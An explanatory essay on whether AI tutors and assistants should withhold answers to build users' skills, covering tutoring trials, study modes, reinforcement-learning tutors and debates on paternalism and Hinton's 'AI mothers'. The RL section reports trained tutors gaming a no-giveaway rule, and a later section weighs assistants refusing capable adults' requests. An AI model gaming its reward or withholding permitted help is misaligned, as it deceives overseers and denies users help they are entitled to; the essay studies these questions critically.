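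A designer could change this by letting skill grow with practice. Suppose the office worker gets a hard formula right 30% of the time, and each unaided attempt raises her chance by 10 points, up to 90%. If the assistant advises her on all ten of this month's hard formulas and she always follows the advice, she gets ten right but still has a 30% chance alone. If it stays silent for the first six, she can expect to get 3.3 of those right, plus the last four with advice, for a total of 7.3. She loses 2.7 correct formulas this month, but her chance alone rises to 90%, a gain of 0.6 correct formulas for each one she later writes without advice. Silence is therefore worthwhile if she will write at least five more alone.

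### Deliberate delays

Designers can also give users a chance to try first by putting a small obstacle, often called friction, between them and the help. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, gave 66 people puzzles in which they slid cars around a crowded board to free a red one. In one mode, players clicked a button when they wanted help. In the other, they decided beforehand how long they could be idle before the program stepped in. Each second cost them one cent, and each move by the program cost five.

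Players did about equally well in both modes but thought better of the AI when it used the timer. The timer also partly solves a problem with Wood and Wood's algebra program, which couldn't tell whether a silent pupil was thinking or lost. The user sets in advance how long a silence should count as being lost. However, the AI helped by taking over and making the moves itself, and the study compared players' performance and opinions, not what they had learned.

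A stronger form of friction is to have learners work alone before they get help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested this with 334 university students preparing for an exam. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after a period of reading on their own, and some could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did significantly better than those who had to wait.

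A tutor may be most useful when a paragraph stops making sense, and the delay would have withheld help at that point. Reading alone also differs from attempting a problem alone, so the result doesn't refute productive failure. But it does show that a delay can remove useful help along with the temptation to avoid thinking.

Unrestricted chatbots have also helped elsewhere. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which medical students reviewed orthopedics for a week with either ChatGPT or ordinary internet resources. The ChatGPT group scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an unassisted exam, although 15 of the 125 students withdrew. Friction is probably most useful when people would otherwise copy the answer, as many did in the fraction experiments.

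### Help that rises and falls

Waiting affects only when help arrives. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents CoMeT, a programming tutor that also adjusts how much help it gives, following the contingent rule from the pyramid studies.

The researchers first divide each program into the decisions it depends on. A bus-fare calculator, for example, needs a decision about whether to add a surcharge before or after a discount. When the learner is stuck on a decision or asks the tutor to write the code, CoMeT moves through up to four steps:

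1. It names the decision and points to where the answer can be found.
2. It asks again with a specific hint.
3. It works through a similar but smaller problem and asks the learner to apply the same reasoning.
4. It makes that one decision itself, explains it, and continues.

If the learner uses the help, CoMeT returns to step 1, whereas the algebra program by Wood and Wood reduced its help by only one level after a success. Withdrawing help faster risks giving too little on the next decision, but a learner who needs more can get it within a few messages. CoMeT counts requests for help and demands for the code toward the same limit, so a learner can't restart the steps by changing the request.

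The trial compared CoMeT with two other tutors. One answered questions or wrote code on request. The other asked questions and relented only when the learner was giving up or the questioning had gone on too long. All three used the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The analysis covered 131 adults, who each completed three Python tasks, one with each tutor.

| Measure | Answers on request | Only asks questions | CoMeT |
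|---|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on the approach (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.27 | 3.28 |
| Frustration (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Messages from the learner per session | 5.0 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| Sessions in which the learner asked it to build something | 51% | 24% | 50% |
| Sessions in which it put its own work into the learner's workspace | 24% | 9% | 48% |
| Complete programs it wrote in the chat, per session | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.89 |

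People using CoMeT reported thinking about their approach as much as they did with the questioning tutor, and feeling less frustrated. CoMeT also wrote more code than the tutor that answered on request. An assistant can evidently write much of the code and still leave the user with decisions to make.

Hou and colleagues also report that CoMeT gave the full answer in only one session in 16, compared with three in five for the answering tutor. The comparison is misleading because they counted the two differently. For the answering tutor, they counted any session in which it produced a complete program, but for CoMeT, only sessions that triggered an emergency rule for learners who were giving up or had gone through too many rounds of help. The table shows that CoMeT wrote complete programs in the chat about as often as the answering tutor did. The main difference was what the learner had to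 go through before getting one.

The trial had no unaided test at the end, so nobody knows whether CoMeT's users became better programmers. They rated their ability to do the task alone slightly higher with CoMeT than with the other tutors, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The analysis also left out the 31 people who didn't complete all three tasks, each with a different tutor, and some of those people may have quit because they were frustrated.

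CoMeT's records show a difficulty with fading in conversation. The contingent rule reduces help after a success, but learners often don't answer the question. Of the 515 times CoMeT reduced its help, only 282 followed an answer. On most of the others, the learner had pasted in a plan or some code. Hou and colleagues checked how often CoMeT later had to make the decisions that were still open when it reduced its help. It had to make 65% of them when the learner had written about the wrong decision, but only 20% to 34% when the learner had written about the right one, even when the message was short.

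They conclude that a tutor should focus on what a message is about rather than how much information it contains. But the 65% figure comes from only 20 open decisions. The measure also can't detect a learner who says "it's fine," stops asking for help and has understood nothing.

Another design leaves the teaching to a person. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *ParaTutor*, an assistant for parents who help with mathematics homework. It suggests strategies and wording to the parent and shows the child pictures of the problem. One father interviewed for the project knew that drawing would help but said he wasn't good at it. In a test with 23 parents and children, ordinary AI help often gave useful explanations but didn't consistently keep the child reasoning, while ParaTutor increased children's engagement with the problems. The parent can also use knowledge that isn't in any chat log, such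 as how the child usually behaves just before giving up.

### Training on the student's later success

CoMeT's designers wrote its rules by hand. Other researchers had a tutor learn its own rules through reinforcement learning, using a score for each practice conversation as the reward. Training takes thousands of these conversations, so another language model plays the student.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, give each conversation the score

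r = s − λ × v

where s is the share of the student's attempts at the problem that are right after the conversation. The number v is 1 if a judge, also a language model, finds that the tutor gave away the solution or taught badly, and 0 otherwise. The penalty for this is λ. For every problem, the tutor holds eight conversations, and training favors the moves in those that scored above the others.

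Suppose a student succeeds on 90% of attempts after a tutor states the answer and on 60% after a tutor gives hints. With no penalty for stating the answer, stating it scores 0.9 and giving hints scores 0.6. With a penalty of 0.5, stating the answer scores 0.4, so training favors hints. Any penalty above 0.3 has the same effect.

The researchers trained the same small model with several penalties.

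| Penalty λ | Rise in the student's success, in percentage points | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty for giving away the solution, training made the tutor much worse at withholding it. Tutors trained with low penalties also found ways around the rule, such as asking the student to add 2 and 3 when that was the only step left. A tutor can also be too cautious to help much. A version of Google's LearnLM, a model made for teaching, gave away the solution in under 1% of conversations but raised the student's success by only 4.3 points.

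The score s is a seriously flawed measure of learning. The student retries the same problem with the whole conversation in front of it, so it can copy the answer if the tutor stated it. The score therefore measures performance with help, and the penalty is meant to compensate for this.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test. Their student attempts a new problem that needs the same method, and the program hides everything the tutor wrote, leaving only the student's own messages. The reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

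gain = (success after − success before) ÷ (1 − success before)

A student who goes from 40% to 55% has gained 15 of a possible 60 percentage points, so the tutor's reward is 0.25. If a judge finds that the tutor said something false or handed over the solution, the tutor gets a fixed penalty instead.

Testing the student on a new problem wasn't enough to stop the tutor from giving away solutions, even though the old answer is no use on the new problem. When Macina and colleagues trained a small tutor without the judge, it gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for the tutor trained with the judge. The student's gain was almost the same (0.23 against 0.25). The student did about as well whether it worked out the method or copied it, presumably because a copied method was still there in its own messages. Giving away solutions no longer raised the tutor's score, but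 it didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it.

Trained with both the test and the judge, the largest tutor learned some good habits nobody had specified. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9% to 22% of its teaching moves, and guiding questions rose from 23% to 41%. But it stopped asking the student to work independently, which removed fading from its teaching. Each training conversation covered a single problem, so the tutor spent time on independent work without receiving the benefit, which would have come on later problems.

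A designer could try to restore fading by scoring the tutor over a series of problems, with less help available on each successive problem. This would take much more computation and require a student that changes from one problem to the next as people do.

### What simulated students leave out

The student in both projects was Llama-3.1-8B, a language model whose training had ended. Like the simulated student in INT-BENCH, it couldn't get discouraged or carry a lesson into the following week. It also couldn't leave for another chatbot. Macina and colleagues chose it because it made real errors instead of pretending to, but they acknowledge that it lacks a person's working memory, feelings and childhood misconceptions.

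It also distinguished poorly between good and bad tutors. Every competent tutor produced a gain of between 0.19 and 0.29, but two weaker ones that gave away the answer in most conversations still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, partly because the student benefits from its own earlier attempts. Macina and colleagues therefore base their claims about teaching quality on other tests. In one, a scoring model rated their largest tutor's replies above a human teacher's 89% of the time. No human learner received those replies, so the result is evidence only that they look like good teaching.

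*PEARL* (2026) describes a more detailed judge, which scores whole tutoring conversations for accuracy, answer leakage and fit with the student's understanding. But a tutor can score well on all of these and still leave a real student unable to solve the next problem.

Real people are harder to measure because their later unaided work happens outside their conversations with the assistant. Someone who stops asking about formulas may have learned to write them, switched to another assistant or changed jobs. The benefit may also take weeks to appear, and it will then be unclear which of several hundred replies produced it.

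In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) trained policies for supporting people's decisions, with either accuracy or learning about the subject as the goal. The policies consistently made people more accurate but improved learning only in specific instances. Learning is probably harder to influence than accuracy, as well as harder to measure, because it also depends on what the person does with the help.

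### Study modes

In July and August 2025, the companies behind the best-known chatbots began to offer everyone a separate learning mode. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a version of ChatGPT that asks guiding questions, gives hints and checks understanding. OpenAI created the mode by giving the model written instructions along with the conversation. It chose this method because instructions are quick to revise, and accepted that the mode would sometimes behave inconsistently. It planned to train the behavior into its main models later.

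According to *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025), Google had concluded that better instructions weren't enough, so it trained LearnLM and then built that model's abilities into Gemini. Guided Learning divides a problem into steps and asks open-ended questions about them.

Anthropic first offered a learning mode to universities. It then added the mode to every user's menu of styles, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. Tom's Guide's *Claude’s new ‘learning modes’ take on ChatGPT’s Study Mode* notes that in the version for programmers, users can write parts of the code themselves. This lets them practice while they work, which may suit a junior programmer better than a separate lesson.

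Instructions can change a model's behavior a great deal. When Macina and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a prompt that spelled out their judge's criteria, its score for avoiding excessive help rose from 0.67 to 0.97. However, a higher score is to be expected when the prompt reveals the criteria, and the student was again simulated.

The best trial with real students, reported in Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), involved 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half the classes used Guided Learning for about two lessons a week over eight weeks, with students working in pairs. Those classes ended 0.258 standard deviations ahead of the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488. Students who were already good at mathematics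 gained more, so the program may have widened the gap between strong and weak students.

Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2.1% of its messages, and in 5% of conversations students were mainly looking for answers. But a teacher set the goals, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion afterwards, while the comparison classes had ordinary lessons without AI. The trial therefore supports Guided Learning combined with this kind of teaching. It can't show whether the mode works better than standard Gemini or how it works for a teenager alone at home. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a British trial with 165 students, qualified teachers also supervised LearnLM's sessions.

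OpenAI's own trial has a similar gap. OpenAI reports that students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students without AI. To find out whether the questions and hints matter, a trial would have to compare study mode with ordinary ChatGPT, as Bastani and colleagues did with their two versions of GPT-4.

These trials also weren't fully independent. Fab AI's registration for the Sierra Leone trial, *Evaluating the impact of Gemini Guided Learning on mathematics achievement*, lists Fab AI as the evaluator and Google DeepMind as a collaborator, and Google's team co-wrote the report. An outside organization, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests, which is a real safeguard.

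### Turning the lesson off

When OpenAI released study mode, its head of education said, "Learning requires friction" (Langreo, 2025, *What Teachers Should Know About ChatGPT's New Study Mode Feature*). But users can easily remove that friction by deleting the study icon from the message box. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* explains how to do this, and adds that the mode may sometimes give a direct answer even when it is on. In a study cited by Hou and colleagues, half of 885 students turned off an assistant's guardrails when they were able to.

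A tutor's effect therefore depends on how many people stay with it. Suppose a strict tutor teaches 10 units an hour, but 60% of students leave for a chatbot that teaches them 2. The average is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 units. A gentler tutor that teaches 7 units and loses only 10% of students averages 6.5. In a trial that measured only the students who stayed, the strict tutor would wrongly look better. CoMeT's fourth step may help keep students, because it lets a learner who is really stuck get past the problem without leaving.

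OpenAI also lets parents schedule "study hours" during which a teenager's new conversations start in study mode, and it lets some schools and universities require the mode. Neither setting covers every kind of conversation in ChatGPT, and neither can stop a student from opening a different chatbot.

Competition makes it harder for any one company to be strict. McKay reports in *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race* that Google launched Guided Learning eight days after study mode and offered students in some countries a free year of its paid service. A company that wants students to become subscribers risks losing them if its assistant won't just give answers and its competitors' assistants will. It also gains little when an office worker learns to write formulas and stops asking for them, unless she comes back with harder work.

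Companies can measure use much more easily than competence. Google & Fab AI write that the high uptake in Sierra Leone carries "just as much promise" as the test results. Uptake matters because a program can't teach students who don't open it, and voluntary use of educational technology is often around 5%. But the girl whose brother supplied nine of her ten answers could log as many hours as a student who worked out the answers herself.

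An assistant could measure users' competence by occasionally offering them a short problem to solve alone, some weeks after helping them with similar ones. Users who accepted would differ from those who refused, so a company would have to randomly assign users different kinds of help beforehand and try to test everyone in the experiment. Schools are in the best position to insist on seeing results from such tests, because they can arrange the tests themselves and their students still have to take exams alone.

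## May an assistant withhold help for a person's own good?

Students eventually sit an exam without their chatbot, but an office worker may never have to show that she can write a spreadsheet formula. If she asks for one and the assistant gives her only a hint because it predicts that she would benefit from practice, it is limiting her choice for her own good, which is paternalistic.

The father with the latch withholds help for his daughter's good every day, and few people object. He has authority over her and a duty to look after her, and he has known her since she was born, so he can usually tell whether she is tired, bored or stuck. She is also too young to weigh an afternoon's frustration against the use of a skill ten years later, so somebody has to do it for her. An assistant rarely has any of these justifications. Nobody has put it in charge of the office worker, it may know her only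 from a few lines of text, and she can decide for herself which skills are worth her time. In the takeover model, the father sets the value of his daughter's own success, but an adult learner normally has the right to set that value herself.

Adults differ a great deal, though, as three invented users show:

- A 19-year-old student asks for full solutions to her practice problems two weeks before an exam.
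- The office worker asks for a formula 20 minutes before a meeting.
- A retired man with early dementia asks the assistant to pay his bills. He can still pay them himself, slowly and with occasional mistakes.

### Should competence count as help?

One reason to count it is that people judge their own learning badly, so the student may believe that reading solutions will prepare her. If she knew about the fraction experiments, she might ask for something else. Designers also can't avoid the issue by staying neutral, because always supplying the answer affects people's skills just as surely as never supplying it.

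However, an assistant usually has less evidence than the person does about what is good for them. It may have no information about the office worker's meeting, or about her plans to leave soon for a job without spreadsheets. If it withholds the formula, she is worse off now for the sake of a benefit that may never come. An adult who has to justify ordinary requests to software also loses some freedom, even when the software is right about what is good for her.

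Some of these mistakes are also easier to undo than others. If the office worker gets the formula when she would have liked to learn, she can ask for an explanation tomorrow. If she gets a hint when she needed the formula, she goes into the meeting without it. For the student, withholding the solution is the easier mistake to undo. She can always look at it later, but once she has read it, she can't attempt the problem fresh.

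Designers can resolve much of the disagreement by distinguishing between adding an explanation and withholding help. An assistant can give the office worker the formula she asked for and add a sentence about how it works, which she can skip. To support a person's competence, an assistant needs to withhold help only when seeing the answer would ruin the practice, as it would for the student.

### What training assumes about the person

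In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Christian (2025) argues that each way of training a machine to do what people want implies a different relationship between the machine and the person.

In reward design, a person writes down a numerical reward and the machine learns to collect it. Christian compares this to a superior setting incentives for subordinates, who find loopholes. In the 1990s, David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer program for taking possession of the ball. It learned to vibrate its paddle beside the ball and so "took possession" many times a second. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her younger brother use the toilet, then discovered that she was force-feeding him water. Reward design differs from a family in that the person who wants help sets the rewards, not the carer. Christian also regards rewards as a short-term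 tactic for parents, not the foundation of care.

A machine can instead learn from demonstrations, by inferring a person's goal from what they do and adopting it. Christian likens this to a teacher and an apprentice. Stanford researchers used the method to teach a radio-controlled helicopter stunts that human pilots had flown. This method comes closer to care, because the machine takes on someone else's goal. But it works badly for people who can't demonstrate what they need, such as an old man who has trouble getting out of a chair. It can also do harm, because a machine that watched a compulsive gambler would infer that he wants to gamble and help him do it.

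Learning from preferences requires only that people recognize what they want when they see it. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person choose the better of two video clips a few hundred times, which took about an hour. Developers then used the method on text, paying raters to compare a chatbot's answers. Christian says the resulting assistant gives the response a focus group would most approve of. The user may have little in common with that group.

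These methods all treat the person as a boss, a teacher or an audience member rather than a learner, and nothing in the training measures what she will be able to do later. Christian still thinks the field has moved toward care, which he says must include empowering people "to no longer need care." He illustrates the danger of care that fails to do this with Ray Bradbury's 1950 story "The Veldt", in which an automated house does everything for a family. The father removes a picture-painting machine so that his son will learn to paint, but by then the boy doesn't want to do anything except look, listen and smell.

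### Grounds for saying no

Caring for someone sometimes requires refusing what they plainly want. Christian suggests four grounds on which a parent, and perhaps a machine, might refuse: the carer's own values, the person's future self, their higher purposes, and an objective idea of well-being. He doesn't choose among them.

A parent who stops a child from putting metal in a socket acts on their own values, because their wish that the child not be electrocuted outweighs the child's wish. Christian sees a communal version of this in chatbots that refuse to help with bombs or fraud. But those refusals protect other people, and that justification doesn't extend to refusing the three users. A university may forbid the student to hand in a chatbot's work as her own, but mainly to keep grades fair. A software company might prefer customers who can write formulas, but that doesn't entitle it to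 the office worker's 20 minutes or to a say in how the retired man pays his bills.

The appeal to a future self works best for the student, who has an exam in two weeks and will almost certainly be glad then of the practice. The office worker will be glad of the formula in an hour but may not care in five years. The retired man may later be unable to judge whether the assistant decided well, so his earlier wishes are a better guide. If he said last year that he wanted to manage his own money for as long as he could, the assistant has a reason to let him try. Christian mentions the Time Well Spent movement of 2016, which urged social media companies to serve the preferences people have when they look back. But people can come to approve of whatever they have grown used to, so gratitude afterwards doesn't prove that a refusal was right.

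Higher purposes matter when a person's own goals conflict. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, Gopnik says that she would rather write her column than scroll through bad news, yet finds the scrolling irresistible. She realized she had to turn off the internet to finish on time. Because she chose the restriction herself, nobody overrode her. A student who asks on Monday for only hints and then demands answers on Thursday night has also told the assistant which goal she ranks higher. The office worker hasn't expressed any conflict, so an assistant that refused her for the sake of a higher purpose would be inventing that purpose.

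The appeal to objective well-being, which is also one of Gopnik's three aims of care, sets aside what the person wants. Christian cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who showed that wanting and liking depend on distinct systems in the brain, so people can want things they don't enjoy. There is good evidence that practice would help the student, but nobody has shown that the office worker needs to know spreadsheet formulas to live well. The retired man's well-being is a reason to give him more help, since an unpaid heating bill or a missed pill can do damage that no amount of practice makes up for. Cooper (2026), in *Can AI Free Women from the Mental Load of Caregiving?*, describes the promise of an AI agent that tracks an elderly father's medications, monitors for warning signs and drafts emails to his doctors. The pitch is addressed to his worried child, so someone other than the father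 may be deciding what is good for him.

An adult's own ranking of her goals is the best basis for refusing to help her, because the assistant can learn it by asking. The other grounds can justify offering practice or giving a warning, but they rarely justify withholding an answer that a capable adult still wants after hearing the reasons against it.

### Losing more than skills

Some researchers fear that people will lose more than particular skills. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "human enfeeblement" for the danger that people will hand over so much work that they no longer know how to maintain their own civilization. He compares them to passengers on a cruise ship that machines run. Rousse, who wants designers to move "from catering to caring," thinks the greater danger is that people will stop engaging with the world at all. In his view, an assistant that puts people's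 vague concerns into words gives them less practice at caring about things.

Rousse's argument suggests more concern about tasks that require a person to work out what she thinks. The office worker loses little when an assistant writes her formula. But if she vaguely senses that her team treats a colleague unfairly and asks for a letter of complaint, the assistant may write a persuasive one before she has worked out what she objects to. To show what such work can achieve, Rousse cites the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women identify widespread mistreatment and organize against it. By the same reasoning, the retired man may lose little when an assistant handles his bills, but much more when it writes his letters to his grandchildren.

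Rousse supports this with philosophy rather than measurements. He overstates it when he says that letting AI draft our communications severs the path from a vague concern to real commitment. People have long relied on secretaries and greeting cards. A draft can also help someone find out what she thinks when she sees that it isn't what she meant. The risk is probably greatest when she sends it unchanged. Researchers could test this by asking people to write about a real dispute, giving half of them an AI draft first, and interviewing everyone a month later about what they had wanted and whether they still stood by it.

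Even if Rousse is right, the assistant needn't refuse to write the letter. He asks designers to help people find provisional words for their concerns, and an assistant could do that by asking the office worker what bothered her most before it starts writing.

### AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, worries about human survival. He expects AI to become far more intelligent than people and argues that trying to keep it permanently subservient won't work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, because his example of a less intelligent being guiding a more intelligent one is a child with its mother. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he says in MacDailyNews' *‘Godfather of AI’ warns artificial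 general intelligence may arrive years sooner* (2025), adding that people can fire an assistant but, thankfully, not their mother.

Hinton thinks present systems are nothing like this. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that their main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them, not people's well-being. He predicts that most caring systems would choose to keep their maternal instinct because they wouldn't want people to die. But EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that in October 2026 he was still asking whether a protective disposition would last in a system that could change its own code.

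Csaba Balogh's *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* examines part of this problem in a toy world. A network must set aside its own task, which Balogh compares to a video game, when someone asks for water. A designer might multiply each action's value by a score for how acceptable it is. As an invented example, suppose fetching water has a value of 10 and a score of 1, while ignoring the request to keep playing has a score of 0.2. The network keeps playing once the game is worth more than 50, because 0.2 × 50 equals 10. Balogh avoids this with a veto on unacceptable actions, and his protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. The guarantee depends on the veto and the rules for updating the network staying protected. Hinton's prediction is about whether the network would choose to keep its veto, and Balogh has no general result on that.

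Fei-Fei Li, another pioneer of AI, told CNN that Hinton's proposal was "the wrong way to frame it", according to ABC17 News. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. TechCentral.ie also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who objects that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. He argues that machines could at best simulate care, and that the simulation might not last when incentives change. Hinton could reply that his proposal requires protective behavior, not the biology behind it. But that wouldn't resolve the worry about changing incentives, which is close to the one Hinton raised himself.

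A commenter in the online discussion *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* cites house cats as a more favorable precedent, since they get a more intelligent species to look after them partly by exploiting its maternal instinct. The example is only partly reassuring, because people also decide where their cats live, what they eat and whether they may have kittens.

Gopnik's column, which predates Hinton's proposal, also applies caregiving to AI, but with humans as the caregivers. Parents have always had to raise independent beings who share some of their values and may reject others, so she suggests that people could learn from parents how to guide autonomous machines, if such machines ever exist. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she argued in a later talk that current language models are a "cultural technology" rather than emerging minds. She compared them to writing and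 print, which also give people access to what other people know. She called the old story of an artificial being that escapes control a distraction from real worries, such as the power of the few companies that control advanced AI. If she is right, giving a language model maternal instincts makes no more sense than giving them to a library. Her comparison to writing and print is less convincing for systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

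Hinton's claim that care would make powerful AI safe is separate from the claim that assistants should foster skill. In E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", which Christian discusses, a machine feeds, clothes and houses people who have become unable to live without it. An AI mother could keep people alive in the same helpless condition, and a drill program can teach fractions without caring about anyone. The experiments on lost skills therefore don't support Hinton's proposal, and a proof that caring machines are safe wouldn't settle whether the student should get a hint. The two claims can also conflict. Hinton finds it reassuring that nobody can fire their mother, but being able to fire an assistant is one of an office worker's main protections.

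### When dependence is acceptable

People rely on others and on tools for things they couldn't do themselves. Most adults can't repair their own brakes or remove an appendix, and many use a calculator to divide large numbers. Nobody thinks they have lost their autonomy, because they still choose their own goals and have more time to pursue them. Willison (2025) quotes Gopnik's view that cultural technologies play an important role in increasing human capacities. Gopnik notes in her talk that Socrates thought books were a terrible idea because a reader couldn't question them, but few people now think we would be better off without books.

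Learning also takes time away from other things. Suppose the office worker would need 40 hours to learn to write formulas well, and would then save five minutes on each formula compared with asking the assistant. She would have to write 480 formulas to recover that time, which would take more than nine years at one formula a week.

This is a good argument for giving up most of a skill, but not all of it. Someone who delegates a task still needs to be able to judge the result, get it corrected if it is wrong, and leave if the helper stops being useful. For example, a person who enters 48 × 52 on a calculator and sees 24.96 should realize that she has misplaced a decimal point, since 50 × 50 is 2,500. She can do this even if she can't multiply the numbers exactly in her head.

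| User | To judge the result | To get it corrected | To leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Solve a similar problem alone | Find the step that went wrong | Pass the exam unaided |
| Office worker | Add up a few rows by hand | Explain what the formula should have done | Keep her files in a format other tools can open |
| Retired man | Notice an unusual payment, or have someone who will | Know whom to call | Have a trusted person who can take over |

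The student needs nearly the whole skill. The office worker needs much less and could leave the details of formulas to an assistant for the rest of her career. The retired man may not be able to keep even that much, but his daughter can check his account for him, and he can remain free to run his life as long as the people who check are on his side.

Patients similarly can't judge a surgeon's operation, but medical boards license surgeons, other doctors give second opinions, and courts hear complaints. Calculators don't need such institutions because they rarely make mistakes, and their makers earn nothing from each additional sum. AI assistants make mistakes that are harder to spot, and fewer institutions check them. Gopnik notes that even a hot-dog stand has to comply with many regulations, and she wants legal rules like those on libel and liability to settle who is responsible for misinformation.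 In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, she adds that schools will have to teach how AI gives people both true and completely false information.

It is uncertain whether people can keep the ability to judge work they no longer do. Shen and Tamkin's programmers, for example, fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors, the skill they would need to check an assistant's code. If judging depends on regular practice, the office worker should occasionally write a formula herself to check that she still can.

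### Who decides

An assistant that doesn't know whether someone wants to learn can ask. Suppose a finished formula is worth 10 to a person who only wants the task done and 4 to one who wants to learn, while a hint is worth 2 to the first and 10 to the second. Asking lets the assistant give the more useful kind of help, but the interruption subtracts 1, so asking is worth 9 either way. If p is the chance that the person wants to learn, the formula is worth 10 − 6p on average and the hint 2 + 8p, so asking is best when p is between about 17% and 88%. If the answer also applies to the next 50 requests, the interruption subtracts only about 0.02 from each, and asking is best unless the assistant is already almost certain.

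This is an argument for a setting that the user chooses once and can change later. Such a setting also avoids most of the problem of paternalism, since a student who has asked for hints is getting what she asked for. How hard it should be to change is less clear. A setting she can turn off with one click gives her little protection the night before a deadline, but one she can't turn off at all may leave her stuck on a problem she has good reason to skip. A one-hour delay before the change takes effect would stop some impulsive requests and still leave her in control. The retired man should choose his settings while he is able to, and name someone who can change them when he no longer can. The office worker should get the finished formula by default.

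An assistant that holds something back should tell the user. Otherwise, like the children with the pipe toy, the office worker could mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of "pastoral power", which people have trouble recognizing as power because they experience it as care. Fukui applies the idea to how developers train models, but it also describes the risk of an assistant that quietly manages its users for their own good. The office worker can object to a hint only if she knows it replaced an answer, and she should also know how to get the answer.

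The company behind the assistant has a stake in the decision, because it may earn more from customers who keep needing it. Both giving help freely and withholding it could serve that interest. In the CoMeT trial, people sent far more messages to the tutors that held back than to the one that answered on request, so a company that charges by use, or advertises heavy use to investors, could profit from giving hints. It could also give hints to everyone and sell the full answers. Christian observes that Netflix's developers know what people click on and how long they watch, but know much less about whether a late-night binge was good for them. Similarly, a company that tracks only how much people use its assistant knows much less about whether that use is good for them.

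Adults should therefore decide how much help they get with their own work. Schools can set limits for coursework, and parents can do so for young children. The company still chooses the default, which affects everyone who never opens the settings. People need to know how that default affects their abilities to give informed consent to it. Legislators could require large companies to compare how well users work without the assistant under different defaults, with an outside organization running the tests and publishing the results. If the office worker saw those results and still wanted finished formulas, the company would have no reason to stop her.
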